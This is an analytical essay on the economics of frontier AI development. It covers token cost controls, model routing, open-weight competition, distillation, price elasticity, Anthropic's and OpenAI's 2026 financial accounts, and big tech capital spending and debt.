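BlockBeats' *UBS* reports that the Swiss bank UBS interviewed about 13 corporate IT executives for a June study. About 60 percent of their organisations, or roughly eight, regarded the cost of tokens and computing as a substantial problem. This figure does not measure how many switched to cheaper models.

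Another UBS report, published on 23 June, found that 60 percent of companies were introducing some kind of "guardrail" to monitor or control token use, according to Caixin's *瑞银：60%的企业正通过设立“护栏”机制控制AI支出* (2026). A guardrail might be a spending cap or a warning about waste, so a company could have one without changing models. In *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*, 赵 attributes the figure to earlier UBS research, possibly the same 13 or so interviews. None of these accounts gives the wording of UBS's question. UBS also saw technology companies moving simpler tasks to Chinese open-weight models, but the accounts give no percentage for this.

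UBS expected controls to slow the growth of spending, not reverse it. In its example, a company spends 100 on tokens and expects to spend 150 a few months later. After removing waste, it might spend 120 to 130, but its spending would not drop to 80. Spending would therefore grow by 20 to 30 percent instead of 50 percent, and frontier developers would get less of that growth if part of it went to cheaper models.

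In August UBS reported that cost control had "not yet translated into a pullback in AI spending", according to Wallstreetcn's *UBS Corporate Survey* (2026). Some companies automatically moved employees who had used up a quota to a lesser model. But the large companies in the sample, mostly outside the technology industry, still relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. They worried more than technology companies did about security and legal compliance, which made Chinese models harder to adopt.

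A larger American survey supports the same conclusion. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior leaders, and 82 percent of those whose organisations were investing in AI said their organisation was concerned about token use and its cost. In April 2025, 35 percent had expected that a year later they would be spending at least $10 million. TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* reports that only 23 percent said they were. EY may not have asked the same organisations both times, so the gap is only rough evidence that spending grew more slowly than planned.

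Many companies had hardly started using agents. In a UBS survey of about 130 companies, only 8 percent were using them on a large scale. Another 37 percent had limited use, 29 percent were running trials, and 26 percent used only products such as coding assistants. New users could therefore keep total spending growing even while experienced users economised.

### Sending easy work to cheaper models

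Routing means sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. One common method is to try the cheap model first and call the expensive one only if the task proves too difficult. The average cost per task is then:

cheap model's cost + (share of tasks passed on × frontier model's cost)

Suppose a cheap model costs $5 per task and a frontier model $50, the same ratio as the prices of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5. If a company tries the cheap model first on every task and it handles 80 percent of them, the average cost is $5 plus a fifth of $50, or $15, which is 70 percent less than using the frontier model for everything. The frontier developer receives two thirds of the company's remaining spending, but that averages $10 per task instead of $50.

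With these prices, routing saves money if the cheap model can handle more than 10 percent of tasks, provided somebody notices its failures. If an unnoticed mistake costs $1,000 to fix, 3.5 extra mistakes in every 100 tasks would cancel the saving. Routing therefore suits work that is easy to check, such as code that a computer can test.

The legal AI company Harvey gives routine tasks to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese account of a July Wall Street Journal report. A software tool lets GLM-5.2 call Fable 5 when a task looks too hard.

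Harvey's total use of AI also grew, from 1 trillion tokens in January to 12 or 13 trillion in May. How it divides work between frontier and cheaper models is not public, but if it had sent everything to frontier models in January and only a fifth of 12 trillion tokens in May, frontier models would still have processed 2.4 times as many tokens as before. A customer can move most of its work to cheaper models and still buy more tokens from frontier models, but only if its total use grows fast enough.

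Cursor, which makes software for programmers, tested a mix of models by having AI build a web browser from scratch. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 throughout cost slightly more than $10,000. Using Cursor's own model, Composer, together with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Even if all of the $1,339 had gone to Anthropic, frontier developers would need more than seven times as many such projects to earn the same revenue.

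The test is weaker evidence about routing than the prices suggest. Cursor ran it on only one project and has an interest in the result because it sells Composer. The Chinese account does not compare the quality of the browsers. It also does not mention a run with Opus 4.8 alone, so some of the saving may have come from replacing GPT-5.5 rather than from mixing models.

Companies had little experience with routing a year earlier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of Azure customers that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of those customers sent more than 90 percent of their work to a single model, which suggests they were trying out alternatives rather than dividing tasks among them.

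Switching had become easier by July 2026. The data analysis company Hex reported that about half its customers had connected Kimi to their work within two weeks. Connecting a model costs little, however, and that figure does not measure how much customers used it. One AI supplier had given Pylon, a customer service company, about $1.6 million of free tokens to try to keep it as a customer. Pylon's chief executive said he saw no customer loyalty at all.

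### Share of tokens and share of money

Closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, can receive most of the money even when open-weight models process most of the tokens. Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* summarises a working paper he wrote with Daniel Yue, based on OpenRouter data, in which closed models had most of both. They accounted for about 80 percent of usage but 96 percent of revenue, because they cost about six times as much as comparable open models.

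The table shows what happens if closed models remain six times as expensive as open models while open models take a larger share of tokens. The last column shows how much total usage would have to grow for closed models to earn as much as they did with 80 percent of the tokens.

| Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Closed models' share of spending | Growth in usage needed |
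|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 96% | None |
| 34% | 8% | 92% | 1.2 times |
| 65% | 24% | 76% | 2.3 times |
| 98% | 89% | 11% | 40 times |

Open models reached 65 percent of tokens in June 2026. At this ratio of prices, closed models would still take about three quarters of spending at that share, and open models would need about 98 percent of tokens to take 90 percent of spending. In the earlier example of a $100 billion market, a frontier developer could still pay for a $4 billion training run within a year when cheaper systems took 90 percent of spending.

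The table makes the market look more favourable to frontier developers than it is. Closed models include cheap ones such as GPT-6 Luna, so some spending on closed models is not frontier revenue. The September price cuts may also have reduced the price gap, which had been growing before then. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices of the cheapest class of models halved about every 1.1 years, while prices of the most expensive class did not fall steadily.

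But OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate how much business has moved, because its customers switch easily. Many of those customers are young companies that build apps. The figures also leave out most of the large companies that buy directly from a developer, and UBS found that those companies still mainly use GPT and Claude.

Individual models show the same difference between token use and spending. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses records of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash cost customers about 15 cents per million tokens, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96. Claude processed about 1.5 times as many tokens as Gemini, but customers spent about 21 times as much on it.

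### What buyers will pay extra for

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, could see which model each customer chose and how many tokens it used, but not the text. They used a program to sort about 0.25 percent of requests into categories of use. Role-play and storytelling accounted for more than half of the use of open models. Programming and technology made up more than 80 percent of the use of Claude.

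Demirer and colleagues used an index of eight benchmarks to measure the capability of the models customers bought for each kind of work. In late 2025, the models used for programming averaged 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. The best model available scored above 0.7, but 90 percent of all tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Most customers had therefore decided that the best model was not worth its price for most of their work.

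Buyers do not always choose expensive models for expensive work. OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent to models for help with search engine optimisation (getting a website to appear higher in search results), but 16 cents for legal work. This counts against the expectation that regulated work will support a premium market, though OpenRouter's legal customers may not resemble a large law firm.

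Customers kept moving to better models as they became available. In January 2025 the typical token came from a model that scored 0.30, and by December it came from one that scored 0.44. The average price per token stayed fairly steady over the year, even though the price of any given level of ability fell steeply. Customers as a group spent much of that saving on more capable models. If they continue to do so, they will move on from a good-enough model once they can afford a better one.

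Buyers were also slow to take the largest savings available. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87 to 90 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Open models' share of tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to about 25 percent when xAI released a cheap closed model for programming. Closed models may be better in ways that customers value and benchmarks don't measure, or customers may distrust open models because of privacy concerns, weak support or an unfamiliar name. Distrust can fade when bills get large enough, and the jump in 2026 suggests that some of it did. A real difference in quality would give closed models a more lasting advantage.

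A successful new model may not bring in new revenue right away. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while other leading models lost hardly any customers. Anthropic charged about the same for each new Sonnet as for the last, so in the first few weeks the new model mostly replaced revenue the company was already earning.

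The marginal return on a new model looks smallest in that situation, but the comparison covers only about 20 days on either side of the release. Zhang and colleagues found that, over several months, rivals take most of what an ageing frontier model loses. Anthropic might therefore have lost many of those customers to another company if it had released nothing.

The first model to make a task possible may win customers who stay. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. The figure was similar for those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and much lower for people who took up either model later. The researchers' explanation is that the early customers had a problem no previous model could solve, and built their software around the first one that could. Another possibility is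 that early customers are more enthusiastic. But if the researchers are right, a frontier developer can earn money from a short lead for some time after rivals catch up.

Competition between customers also supports sales of frontier models. Semafor's *AI costs rising for businesses* reports that companies trying to get ahead of their competitors feel pressure to use the most advanced AI. Such a company may reject a model that is good enough for the task if its competitors have a better one.

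### When lower prices raise total spending

Whether a price cut raises or lowers total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 1, the extra usage exactly makes up for the lower price. The table shows what happens when the price of tokens halves.

| Price elasticity of demand | Tokens bought | Total spending |
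|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4% more | 48% less |
| 0.5 | 41% more | 29% less |
| 1 | Twice as many | No change |
| 1.11 | 2.2 times as many | 8% more |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 41% more |

Investors who expect cheaper AI to increase spending often cite the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. Where prices follow costs, this happens only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1.

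The lowest figure in the table comes from the OpenRouter study. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models with different prices and found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This probably understates how much customers care about price, because expensive models also tend to be better, which attracts customers whom the price would otherwise put off.

Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing sellers of the same open-weight model, which several companies often offer at different prices. Across 32,539 daily observations, the elasticity was 0.55 before they allowed for differences between models. It rose to 1.11 when they compared each seller's price changes with those of other sellers of the same model on the same day.

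The elasticity of 1.11 overstates how much demand across the whole market responds to price, so it doesn't establish the Jevons paradox. When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other sellers and would have bought the tokens anyway. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total demand responds much less, so a general price cut would probably reduce spending in the short run.

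Over time, companies can find new uses for cheap AI and build products around it. OpenRouter carried more than 100 trillion tokens in all of 2025, and by October 2026 it carried more than that every week. Mills reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities found lower token prices were increasing usage and that overall AI spending was rising. But over the same period agents spread, models improved and OpenRouter gained customers, so nobody can tell how much of the growth came from lower prices.

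Even if total spending rises, a developer may have less money for its next model. In the earlier example, competition halved the price and cut the developer's margin from $6 per million tokens to $1. The developer would then have to sell six times as many tokens to earn as much as before, which would require an elasticity of about 2.6, far above any of these estimates. If the running cost had also halved, from $4 to $2, the margin would be $3 and selling twice as many tokens would be enough. Falling prices therefore threaten frontier funding much less when they come from lower running costs than when they come from a competitor catching up.

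## Whether developers recover their costs before rivals catch up

A valuable model can still lose money if a cheap rival arrives too soon. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and earns a margin of $500 million a month, so it needs eight months to repay its training cost. If the rival appears after six months, the model has earned $3 billion and the developer is still $1 billion short.

Customers who stay can make up the difference. The condition for breaking even is:

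monthly margin × (months of lead + share of margin kept × months of later sales) ≥ training cost

After the rival arrives, the developer needs another four months of sales to recover its costs if it keeps half its monthly margin, or another 20 months if it keeps a tenth. If sales take three months to build steadily to their full rate, the model earns only $2.25 billion in its first six months, so recovery takes longer.

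A shorter lead reduces what a developer can afford to spend on training. With a four-month lead and no later sales, this model would be worth training only if it cost $2 billion or less. Developers in that position would probably train smaller models, or train new ones less often, before they stopped training altogether.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). A developer that started at $10 per million tokens and had to cut its price at that rate would be charging $2.77 after six months. If running the model still cost $4 per million tokens, the developer's margin would be gone after just over four months.

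But a developer can often cut its own costs too. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the company's GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Astra had tied for first on Epoch's index a month earlier. Customers who switched from Astra to Sol stayed with OpenAI, though they may have paid it less.

How fast prices fall also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving a standard set of mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year, while the cost for harder competition problems fell only 3.2-fold. At the slower rate, the $10 price would still be about $5.60 after six months, enough to leave some margin. Two tests are not much evidence, but they fit the view that a frontier model keeps its value longest on the hardest work.

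### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models especially threaten a developer's margin because any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models range from two to ten months. The table combines figures from Epoch AI; *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from Artificial Analysis; and *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks. The last column applies each lag to the $4 billion model.

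| Tests | Months behind | Margin earned by then |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 | $1 billion to $1.75 billion |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 | $2 billion |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | $2 billion to $3 billion |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | $4 billion to $5 billion |

The model repays its cost before rivals catch up only if the private benchmarks measure the lead correctly. They may well be more reliable than the public ones, because developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or by accident when its questions have spread across the internet. A follower can therefore look closer to the leader on public tests than customers would find it in practice. The rows also cover different periods, and a single release can change the measured gap. DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind on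 the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. The gap on the 17 benchmarks was at its smallest a month later, around the release of R1.

This pressure comes from a few developers. Only 23 of the 324 open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* beat every open model before them, and the recent ones came mainly from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in early December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* If these few companies stopped publishing their models' parameters, closed developers would have longer to recover their costs.

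A developer that matches a rival model's scores doesn't immediately win its customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. That comparison understates the competition, because the Chinese companies charge less and other firms can sell access to their open-weight models without paying them. Even so, the gap would probably be much smaller if customers left as soon as a cheaper model caught up.

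PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. Large customers have built Claude into their systems and rely on Anthropic's support. Hex's customers tried Kimi quickly, which suggests that some other buyers are less tied to their suppliers.

Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes a market in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models then do those tasks far more cheaply. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take more of the repetitive work and that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. If that works, a popular model's users would supply training data that rivals lack, so higher sales would extend its developer's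 lead.

### Copying the answers

Distillation helps followers catch up cheaply. A follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the good answers. It pays only for those answers, while the stronger model's developer paid for all the experiments behind them.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reported testing the method by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when the same base model learned by trial and error instead.

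It is harder to know how much companies distil from one another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they improved anyone's model. But if each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the whole collection would have cost about $800,000, or 0.02% of the cost of the $4 billion model.

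Developers who make cheap models this way still depend on frontier spending that they do not repay. If frontier developers cut back, these followers could keep making existing abilities cheaper, but new abilities would reach cheap models later.

Frontier developers can make their models harder to copy by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They can also keep a model private, but then they lose the sales it would have made. Or they can start distilling it themselves before anyone outside the company has access, so that the first cheap version on the market is their own.

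### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed public evidence of whether a frontier developer can recover its costs before rivals catch up. The company published its results for the first half of 2026 in October, and added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table uses figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

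| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $0.6 billion loss |

Over the nine months, Anthropic lost $1.3 billion from operations on revenue of $33.2 billion. Its costs included developing future models as well as running existing ones, so sales paid for nearly all its work to stay at the frontier. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing, which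 used no cash.

Two items account for most of the third-quarter loss. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing costs are harder to exclude, because a company growing this fast may often need chips at short notice. Computing costs rose by 80 cents for every extra dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters, compared with 32 cents the quarter before.

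The revenue figures also include money that Anthropic does not keep. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company records sales through cloud marketplaces gross, counting the full amount the customer pays before the marketplace takes its share. A developer that counted only its own share would report lower revenue from the same sales.

Press reports do not reliably split computing costs between training and inference. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's first-half costs were $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research. These total $12.1 billion, but Anthropic reported $8.9 billion for all computing and infrastructure, so at least one of Kahn's two figures must include other costs.

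Even if all of Anthropic's spending on computing in the second quarter had gone to serving customers, 52 percent of revenue would have been left over. PitchBook had estimated a gross margin of 44 percent for that quarter, which would require at least $900 million of other selling costs, such as marketplace fees.

The previous year looked much worse. According to reports used by Epoch AI, Anthropic internally projected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, with costs of $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for training. The $1.8 billion left after inference would have covered less than half of the training cost. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was 12 times its level a year earlier, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year. The improvement therefore came from sales growing faster than computing costs, not from cheaper training.

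Price competition had cost Anthropic relatively little by the end of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, or 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. But the September price cuts came eight days before the quarter ended, so most of their effect will appear in later results.

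### Customers who can leave and bills that cannot wait

Anthropic's revenue comes from many customers. More than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together provided 74 percent of its revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Customers who were already buying a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. This is strong evidence that they had not left, but it is little guide to what they would do if Anthropic fell behind, because demand for AI was growing so fast.

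Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, less than it earned in that quarter. The company has been offering lower prices to customers who agree to spend a minimum amount for several years. Such contracts would give Anthropic more time to recover the cost of a model after a rival caught up.

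Anthropic's own promises to suppliers are much larger and last much longer. Reports in October gave different totals because the first version of the registration statement left the overall figure blank and reporters added up different lists of contracts. For example, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) combined $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 with up to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.

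| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing from major partners | Kahn |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus later capacity | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| Roughly $800 billion | An overall estimate from the October version | Mowshowitz |
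| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September | Rijo |

The last figure is Anthropic's own, from the November amendment, and is the best measure of its total commitments. The payments stretch over about two decades. If spread evenly, they would be about $45 billion a year, close to the annual rate at which Anthropic was already spending on computing in the third quarter. But they will be uneven, because the contracts with SpaceX alone are worth up to $120.5 billion and run only until 2029.

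Anthropic could avoid paying some of the $630 billion. Tully calculates that 70 percent, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Cape Fear Advisors note that the SpaceX contracts have a 90-day notice period.

Commitments like these turn part of the running cost into a fixed cost. A developer that reserves enough computing for 1,000 trillion tokens at $4 per million owes $4 billion. If it sells only 500 trillion, each million tokens sold has cost it $8, and at a price of $10 its margin is $2 instead of $6. A rival that takes half its customers therefore cuts its profit by much more than half.

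However, the developer can use the spare chips for training. Because it has already paid for them, it has less reason to count their full price as a cost of the next model. A drop in sales could therefore leave it short of money but with plenty of computing power for research, at least until its contracts ended.

### Profitable models in a company that loses money

Dario Amodei has argued that an AI company can lose more money each year even if every model it makes is profitable. In a simplified example he gave in a 2025 interview, each model earns twice its training cost in the following year, and the next one costs ten times as much to train.

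| Year | Earned by the previous model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nothing | $100 million | $100 million loss |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | $800 million loss |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion loss |

If the company spent another $10 billion in 2026 instead of $100 billion, the $20 billion earned by its latest model would give it a $10 billion profit. It could therefore become profitable by letting its training budget level off, without ending frontier training. A sound business can lose money every year while it is growing quickly.

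Amodei's figures are for revenue, and he assumed that running costs would not change the conclusion. If running the first model took half of its $200 million in revenue, the remaining $100 million would only just cover the training cost. At the 40 percent gross margin projected for Anthropic in 2025, the model would lose $20 million.

Which training costs are counted matters just as much. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on the stock market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai and finds that most of the companies' research computing went to experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. If the final run accounts for 40 percent of spending on research computing, a model with a $1 billion final run costs $2.5 billion to develop, before salaries.

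Sevilla and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 earned more than it cost to run, but not enough to repay its development during its few months as OpenAI's leading model. Its research costs are hard to separate from those of other models, but GPT-5's lead seems to have been too short to recover its development costs, even though the model was popular and had a healthy gross margin.

Anthropic's results fit Amodei's claim better. In the first half of 2026, it had $7.3 billion of revenue left after paying for all its computing, including for new models. That is well above the $4.1 billion it was expected to spend on training in 2025. But it also had $8.0 billion of other costs, such as salaries and share awards. Whether the 2025 models were profitable depends on how much of these other costs went to selling them and how much to developing their successors.

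### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in during 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites audited accounts that reached the public through press reports and show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

Sales have grown quickly since then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had risen from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Its computing costs were rising just as fast. Epoch AI puts its planned computing spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure. Even a full year of revenue at the August 2026 rate would cover only about 80 percent of that. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, by contrast, was 172 percent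 of its computing costs.

If revenue and costs both triple, the loss triples too. OpenAI needs to grow its revenue faster than its costs, as Anthropic did, or slow its spending. In December 2026, Fortune described OpenAI's revenue growth rate as "reportedly stagnating". Revenue could still be rising fast at a steady rate, but it would not be growing faster than costs.

The contrast makes it hard to generalise about frontier models, because how a developer sells its models may affect its finances as much as how long it stays ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models of similar ability and face the same cheap rivals, but Anthropic earns about four fifths of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, while OpenAI also runs ChatGPT for a very large number of people who pay nothing.

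### What the old model would have earned

Published accounts don't show what a developer would have earned by continuing to sell its old models, which is the figure that matters most to the sufficiency argument. Companies report revenue by quarter, not by model, and once they have released a new model they cannot know what they would have sold without it.

Anthropic's third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks its models fell behind OpenAI's, is the nearest thing to a test of how falling behind affects revenue. Many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and some were concerned about how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable models. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. If growth had not slowed, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28 billion instead of $17 billion.

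Only part of that $11 billion gap can be due to the models. No company keeps more than doubling its sales every quarter, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic also released new models during the period, so nobody can tell how it would have done without them. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion while customers were complaining, which could mean they care less about having the best model than developers think. It could also mean even disappointing new models were good enough to keep customers.

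If half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue were margin, it would be earning about $8.5 billion a quarter to put towards training and other costs. A $4 billion model would take more than a year to pay for itself if it prevented the loss of a tenth of that margin, but less than one quarter if it prevented the loss of half. The published accounts are consistent with either loss.

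## How long investors can pay, and what a funding stop would do

How long funding for frontier models lasts depends on who provides it and where they get the money. Lenders could stop funding even a good investment because they get into financial trouble for other reasons or want repayment before the models have earned enough. A company with large profits from another business could keep spending them on AI even while returns were poor.

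### Who pays for the computers

Frontier developers rent much of their computing from larger companies, which build the data centres and recover the cost over several years. The table shows the four biggest builders' expected capital spending for 2026, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). It also shows their free cash flow, the cash their business brings in minus capital spending, from a Chinese business news report (Yicai, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, 2026).

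| Company | Capital spending expected in 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195 billion to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow was about −$26 billion, so cash from their own operations covered nearly nine tenths of the spending. That share is approximate because the companies define capital spending differently. They could have stopped the outflow by cutting spending by about an eighth, and spending would still have been far above the previous year's level.

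Further growth would be much harder to pay for. Yicai reports an industry expectation that capital spending will reach $1.3 trillion in 2027. If the four companies' operations kept generating cash at the third-quarter rate, about $740 billion a year, they would need another $560 billion. Their businesses are growing, so the real gap would probably be smaller. The rating agency S&P expects six large technology companies, including these four, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

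Customers are paying for at least some of the new capacity. Third-quarter cloud revenue rose by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Google, whose cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion. But Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 percent after it announced its results. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that these included record capital spending of $51.4 billion. Some of Alphabet's cash went to other things, including a $5.2 billion European Union fine. Meta's shares also fell after it announced its results, although *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) says they looked strong at first. Microsoft spent less than planned only because suppliers delivered some of its computing capacity late.

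By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. These contracts make a sudden stop expensive, but they also leave the companies with large bills if demand is lower than expected.

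### How little of it is frontier training

Most of this money pays for things other than training frontier models. The same data centres run finished models for customers, host ordinary websites and business software, and run the software that selects which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI.

Epoch AI's figure of $50 billion for OpenAI's computing in 2026 and Anthropic's third-quarter rate of nearly $40 billion a year add up to about an eighth of the four companies' capital spending. Some of that computing serves customers, and most research computing goes to experiments rather than final training runs. A final run costing $1.5 billion, Matsuoka's estimate, would equal only about 0.2 percent of the four companies' capital spending. The comparison is rough because rent spreads the cost of a data centre over years.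 It also leaves out the models that Google and Meta train on their own computers.

A fall in capital spending would therefore not necessarily mean that frontier training had stopped. Companies might cancel data centres meant to serve customers but keep their research budgets. Or they might cut frontier research and keep building computers to run cheap models.

### Advertising profits and frontier research

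Meta and Google earn much of their money from narrow AI. When somebody opens a social media app, an advertising system predicts how likely that person is to click on each ad it could show. Suppose one advertiser offers $2 per click and its ad has a 1 percent chance of being clicked, while another offers $1 and its ad has a 3 percent chance. Showing the first ad earns 2 cents on average and showing the second earns 3 cents, so the system shows the second. Better predictions bring in more money from the same users.

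Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter, almost all of it from advertising. At that rate, a system that raised revenue by 1 percent would bring in about $2.6 billion a year, more than Matsuoka's estimate of the cost of a frontier training run. Yicai notes that Meta gets its return on AI mainly through more effective advertising, while its work on future models and "superintelligence" still needs investment. Alphabet's businesses brought in about $42 billion of cash in the quarter, much of it also from advertising.

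At these two companies, narrow systems earn money that helps pay for frontier research. This can continue for years even if frontier models earn little, because advertisers will buy ads whether or not the company also trains frontier models. Money spent on narrow systems is therefore not always lost to frontier developers, as the sufficiency argument implies it is.

But Meta doesn't have to spend its advertising profits this way. Shareholders would have good reason to ask Meta to put computing into improving advertisements if that earned more per extra dollar than training a frontier model. Meta's revenue rose by 26 percent in the year to the third quarter, but its operating profit rose by only 11 percent, even excluding a large legal charge, so costs were growing faster than sales. A frontier programme funded by another business's profits can last a long time without paying for itself, but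 only while the people who control those profits are willing to keep funding it.

### Borrowing and the Bank of England's warning

Companies that cannot pay for their data centres from current income have to borrow or find partners. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the previous year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

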